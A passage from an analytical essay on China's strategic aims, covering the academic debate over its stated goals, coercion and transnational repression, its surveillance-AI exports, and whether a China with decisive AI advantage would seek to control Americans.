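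"What Does China Want?" finds that the Chinese government cares mostly about staying in power, its borders, its foreign trade, and its authority over Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang. According to the paper, almost all of its major concerns date from the nineteenth century or earlier, so the Party inherited these aims and has not added to them as China grew stronger. The paper finds little mention of global leadership and no sign that China wants to conquer countries it does not already claim.

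In 2026 the same journal published four critical letters by Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues under the title *Correspondence*. Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall object that counting phrases misses important evidence, because Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms, without naming it. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones writes that the data show only what China says it wants. Kang and his coauthors had conceded that nobody can know whether the stated goals are empty, but had argued that the texts at least show what the Party wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones replies that this may still differ from what the Party's leaders believe.

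In his letter, Doshi accuses them of picking convenient evidence and treating missing evidence as proof of absence, according to Minran Liu of the University of Queensland in Pearls and Irritations' *We want to know what China wants*. Liu makes a similar criticism of Doshi's side. If Chinese weapons, anger and even fear all count as signs of ambition, he writes, then no evidence could show that China lacked it.

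In a related reply, Pekingnology asks why people who share Doshi's view of the Party believe its hostile statements but dismiss its friendly ones. It argues that a peaceful message becomes hard for the Party to contradict once 1.4 billion people have been taught it. The Party's sudden retreat from its strict Covid policy in 2022 suggests that such a reversal may not be very hard.

Some scholars take a position between the two readings. In their book on Xi's political thought, Tsang and Cheung (2024) conclude that Xi cares most about keeping his hold on power, and second about China's rise to global preeminence.

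Both sides also have commitments outside the journal. Doshi helped make the policy his book supports, and Kang is a fellow of the Quincy Institute, which argues for a less military American foreign policy. Their dispute matters greatly for Taiwan and Japan but less for who would govern Americans. Doshi describes a China that pushes American forces out of Asia and dominates many poorer countries. Britain continued to govern itself after losing its position as the leading world power in the twentieth century, although a friendly country replaced it.

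### Four aims that people confuse

The Party could want to rule Americans, silence its critics in the United States, change US policy toward China, or make the world safe for one-party rule. The evidence for these aims differs so much that it makes little sense to ask whether China is "hostile" in general.

There is almost no direct evidence that the Party wants to rule Americans. It showed in Hong Kong that it will impose its rule on people who resist, but it claims Hong Kong as Chinese territory and does not claim any part of the United States. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors a smaller American role abroad, says that other great powers do not want US territory and that nuclear weapons ensure they never will. Nuclear weapons could no longer ensure this if AI ever defeated nuclear deterrence.

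The evidence that the Party wants to silence critics abroad is strong and includes the cases of intimidation on US soil. The National Endowment for Democracy (2026), which Congress funds, cites a count by the campaign group Freedom House of direct, physical incidents of transnational repression between 2014 and 2025. China was responsible for more than 20 percent, the largest share of any country. The Party's concern for its own survival explains this aim, even if the Party does not care what most Americans think.

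The Party also clearly wants to change US policy, as most governments do, and it has used coercion to get its way. In October 2025 Beijing announced sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, metals that American factories need for magnets and electronics. Within three weeks, China agreed to suspend the limits and Washington agreed to suspend a new rule that extended its export controls to more Chinese-owned companies. China's leverage came from its mines and refineries, and better AI could give it more ways to apply such pressure. Roy fears that China will use this kind of pressure to gain a veto over its neighbors' policies, which he calls "Finlandization", after the way Finland avoided offending the Soviet Union.

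Making the world safe for one-party rule is the hardest aim to define. Jo and Weiss (2026), in *The Ideology Trap*, separate two questions that Cold War comparisons tend to merge: whether a government thinks its ideology is right for everyone, and how widely it promotes that ideology abroad. They conclude that China today differs from the Soviet Union in important ways. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, considers it fanciful that other countries could copy the Chinese model, because it depends on a bureaucratic tradition about 3,000 years old.

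The Party can still help other rulers stay in power without converting them to its ideology. In *China, Regime Security, & Authoritarian Collaboration*, Greitens (2025) told a congressional commission that China offers foreign governments police training and surveillance technology, while the United States mostly offers military aid. A Chinese-Vietnamese statement of December 2023 promised cooperation to protect "regime security". Greitens expects Beijing to keep exporting such tools when that makes the Party safer, but not to impose a single model of dictatorship where it doesn't need to.

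### Whether Beijing pushes surveillance technology or buyers ask for it

If Beijing were trying to spread its system, it would presumably push other governments to adopt surveillance technology. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) searched company announcements and news reports from 2008 to 2021 to see who buys it. They found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI, mainly facial recognition. Among the 100 largest economies, China had 238 export deals with 83 countries, and the United States had 211 with 57.

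China's exports of surveillance AI went disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies compared with its exports of other advanced technologies, a difference of 22 percentage points in the chance of a deal. American exports showed no such pattern.

Several of their findings suggest that demand from buyers matters a great deal:

- When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy was one standard deviation higher, it was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI that year. In the simplest version of the estimate, the margin of error runs from about zero to 15 points.
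- Purchases did not rise before the unrest, and mature democracies did not buy more when they had unrest.
- Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy.

The economists could not test whether Beijing subsidizes the exports. Greitens and Edward Goldring found that the best predictor of whether a country receives Chinese surveillance technology is how close its official partnership with China is, which suggests that Beijing does play a part. The partnership might lead to the sales, but a ruler who wants Chinese help to stay in power would also have reason to seek both.

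Greitens concluded earlier, in Brookings' *Dealing with demand for China's global surveillance exports*, that both Chinese strategy and local demand drove the exports. Countries with high crime were more likely to buy, and the level of democracy made relatively little difference. That seems to contradict Beraja and his coauthors, but their simple averages are fairly close, at 2.2 Chinese deals for each autocracy or weak democracy and 1.6 for each mature democracy. The tilt toward autocracies and weak democracies becomes much clearer when they account for the buyers' wealth and compare surveillance AI with other technologies.

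These exports may help dictators last. One of the 21 countries that bought the most Chinese surveillance AI during unrest later became a full democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that bought less. Six new democracies are too few to prove much, and a ruler determined to keep power would probably both buy more cameras and rig elections. Autocracies and weak democracies that bought American surveillance AI during unrest also tended to hold worse elections afterward, though this result is less certain. Mature democracies that bought Chinese systems showed no clear decline, so this research gives little reason to expect that Chinese cameras alone would end American democracy.

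### Whether the Party's aims would grow with its power

All of this evidence comes from a period when the Party has faced strong opponents. The most serious reply to Robinson and to Kang and his coauthors is that governments tend to want more when they can get more, and that a decisive advantage would remove the consequences that now restrain the Party. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that states compete because no higher authority protects them, as *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* in India's World explains. A dominant China could therefore interfere with American freedom out of fear that the United States might recover, even if it did not hate that freedom.

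According to Greitens, China's leaders see the United States as a threat to their hold on power at home as well as a military threat. They now deal with American ideas mostly by censoring them in China. With a decisive advantage, they could try to stop Americans from spreading those ideas, and protecting one-party rule could become a reason to control Americans.

China's rise so far only partly supports this reply. Its economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023, while its main territorial claims hardly changed. Roy answers that the claims were already vast because China had once been a great empire, and that a stronger China now enforces them harder. It has built military bases on artificial islands, harassed foreign ships and put more pressure on Taiwan. One of the letters to the journal likewise says that Beijing takes more risks than it used to, even if its goals are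 unchanged. But China still has to reckon with American forces and nuclear weapons, so its behavior to date cannot show what it would do without those restraints.

Earlier dominant powers usually extended their influence, but they ruled other peoples directly mostly where that was easy or seemed necessary for their security. After 1945 the Soviet Union imposed communist governments in much of Eastern Europe, where its army was already in place, and sent tanks to keep them in power in Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Finland, which had fought the Soviet Union hard in two wars, kept its elections but took care not to offend Moscow. China's Qing dynasty likewise conquered Xinjiang in the 1750s but left Korea to govern itself in return for tribute.

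The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to conquer the Soviet Union. But it had few bombs and faced a huge Soviet army in Europe, so its advantage was not decisive. After the Soviet collapse, the United States had no equal. It annexed no country, but it overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq and expanded its alliances up to Russia's border.

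British India is the most worrying precedent. Around 1900, about a thousand senior civil servants, nearly all British, governed some 300 million people. They relied on Indian soldiers, police officers and clerks for most of the work of governing, and British rule became very hard to sustain once enough Indians stopped cooperating. Loyal machines would let a foreign power rule with just as few officials, without depending on anyone's cooperation.

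A government that could easily rule Americans would still need a reason to do so. Britain wanted India's revenue, trade and soldiers, but a country with superintelligence and robot factories would have little use for American workers. Its most obvious motive would be to stop Americans from building a rival AI. It could do that by controlling chip factories and data centers, without interfering in most of daily life. UN inspectors similarly destroyed Iraq's banned weapons after 1991 while Saddam Hussein went on governing. But the country might also decide to watch every American who could design such an AI.

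### Why present intentions are weak evidence

A country's official statements before it becomes dominant are a poor guide to what it will do afterward. In 1935 Congress passed a law to keep the United States out of foreign wars, and ten years later American troops occupied Japan and part of Germany. Someone reading American speeches and newspapers in 1935 would have found very little ambition to occupy either country. So the absence of a Party plan to rule Americans is only mildly reassuring.

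Hostile statements can be just as misleading. Soviet leaders called for world revolution for decades, but the Soviet Union never tried to govern Americans before it broke up in 1991. China armed communist rebels in Southeast Asia under Mao, but under Deng it gradually abandoned them so that it could trade with the governments they were fighting.

China's leaders will change too. Xi is 73, and a lead that took ten years to build might belong to a successor nobody outside China can name today. Legro (2007) argued in *What China Will Want* that neither China's growing power nor its trade would determine its aims, because governments also change course when events discredit the ideas they follow. No Chinese leader has held the kind of power that superintelligence might bring, so even an honest one could not say with confidence how the Party would use it.

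American policy could change the Party's aims. In a passage quoted in ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?*, Doshi warns against openly seeking the end of Party rule, despite his view of Chinese ambitions. If Beijing believed that Washington wanted total victory, he writes, it would have little reason to show restraint. He adds that a China without the Party might be no more restrained, since the end of communist rule in Russia eventually led to Vladimir Putin's rule. Amodei's proposal to undermine autocracies from within comes close to the policy Doshi warns against.
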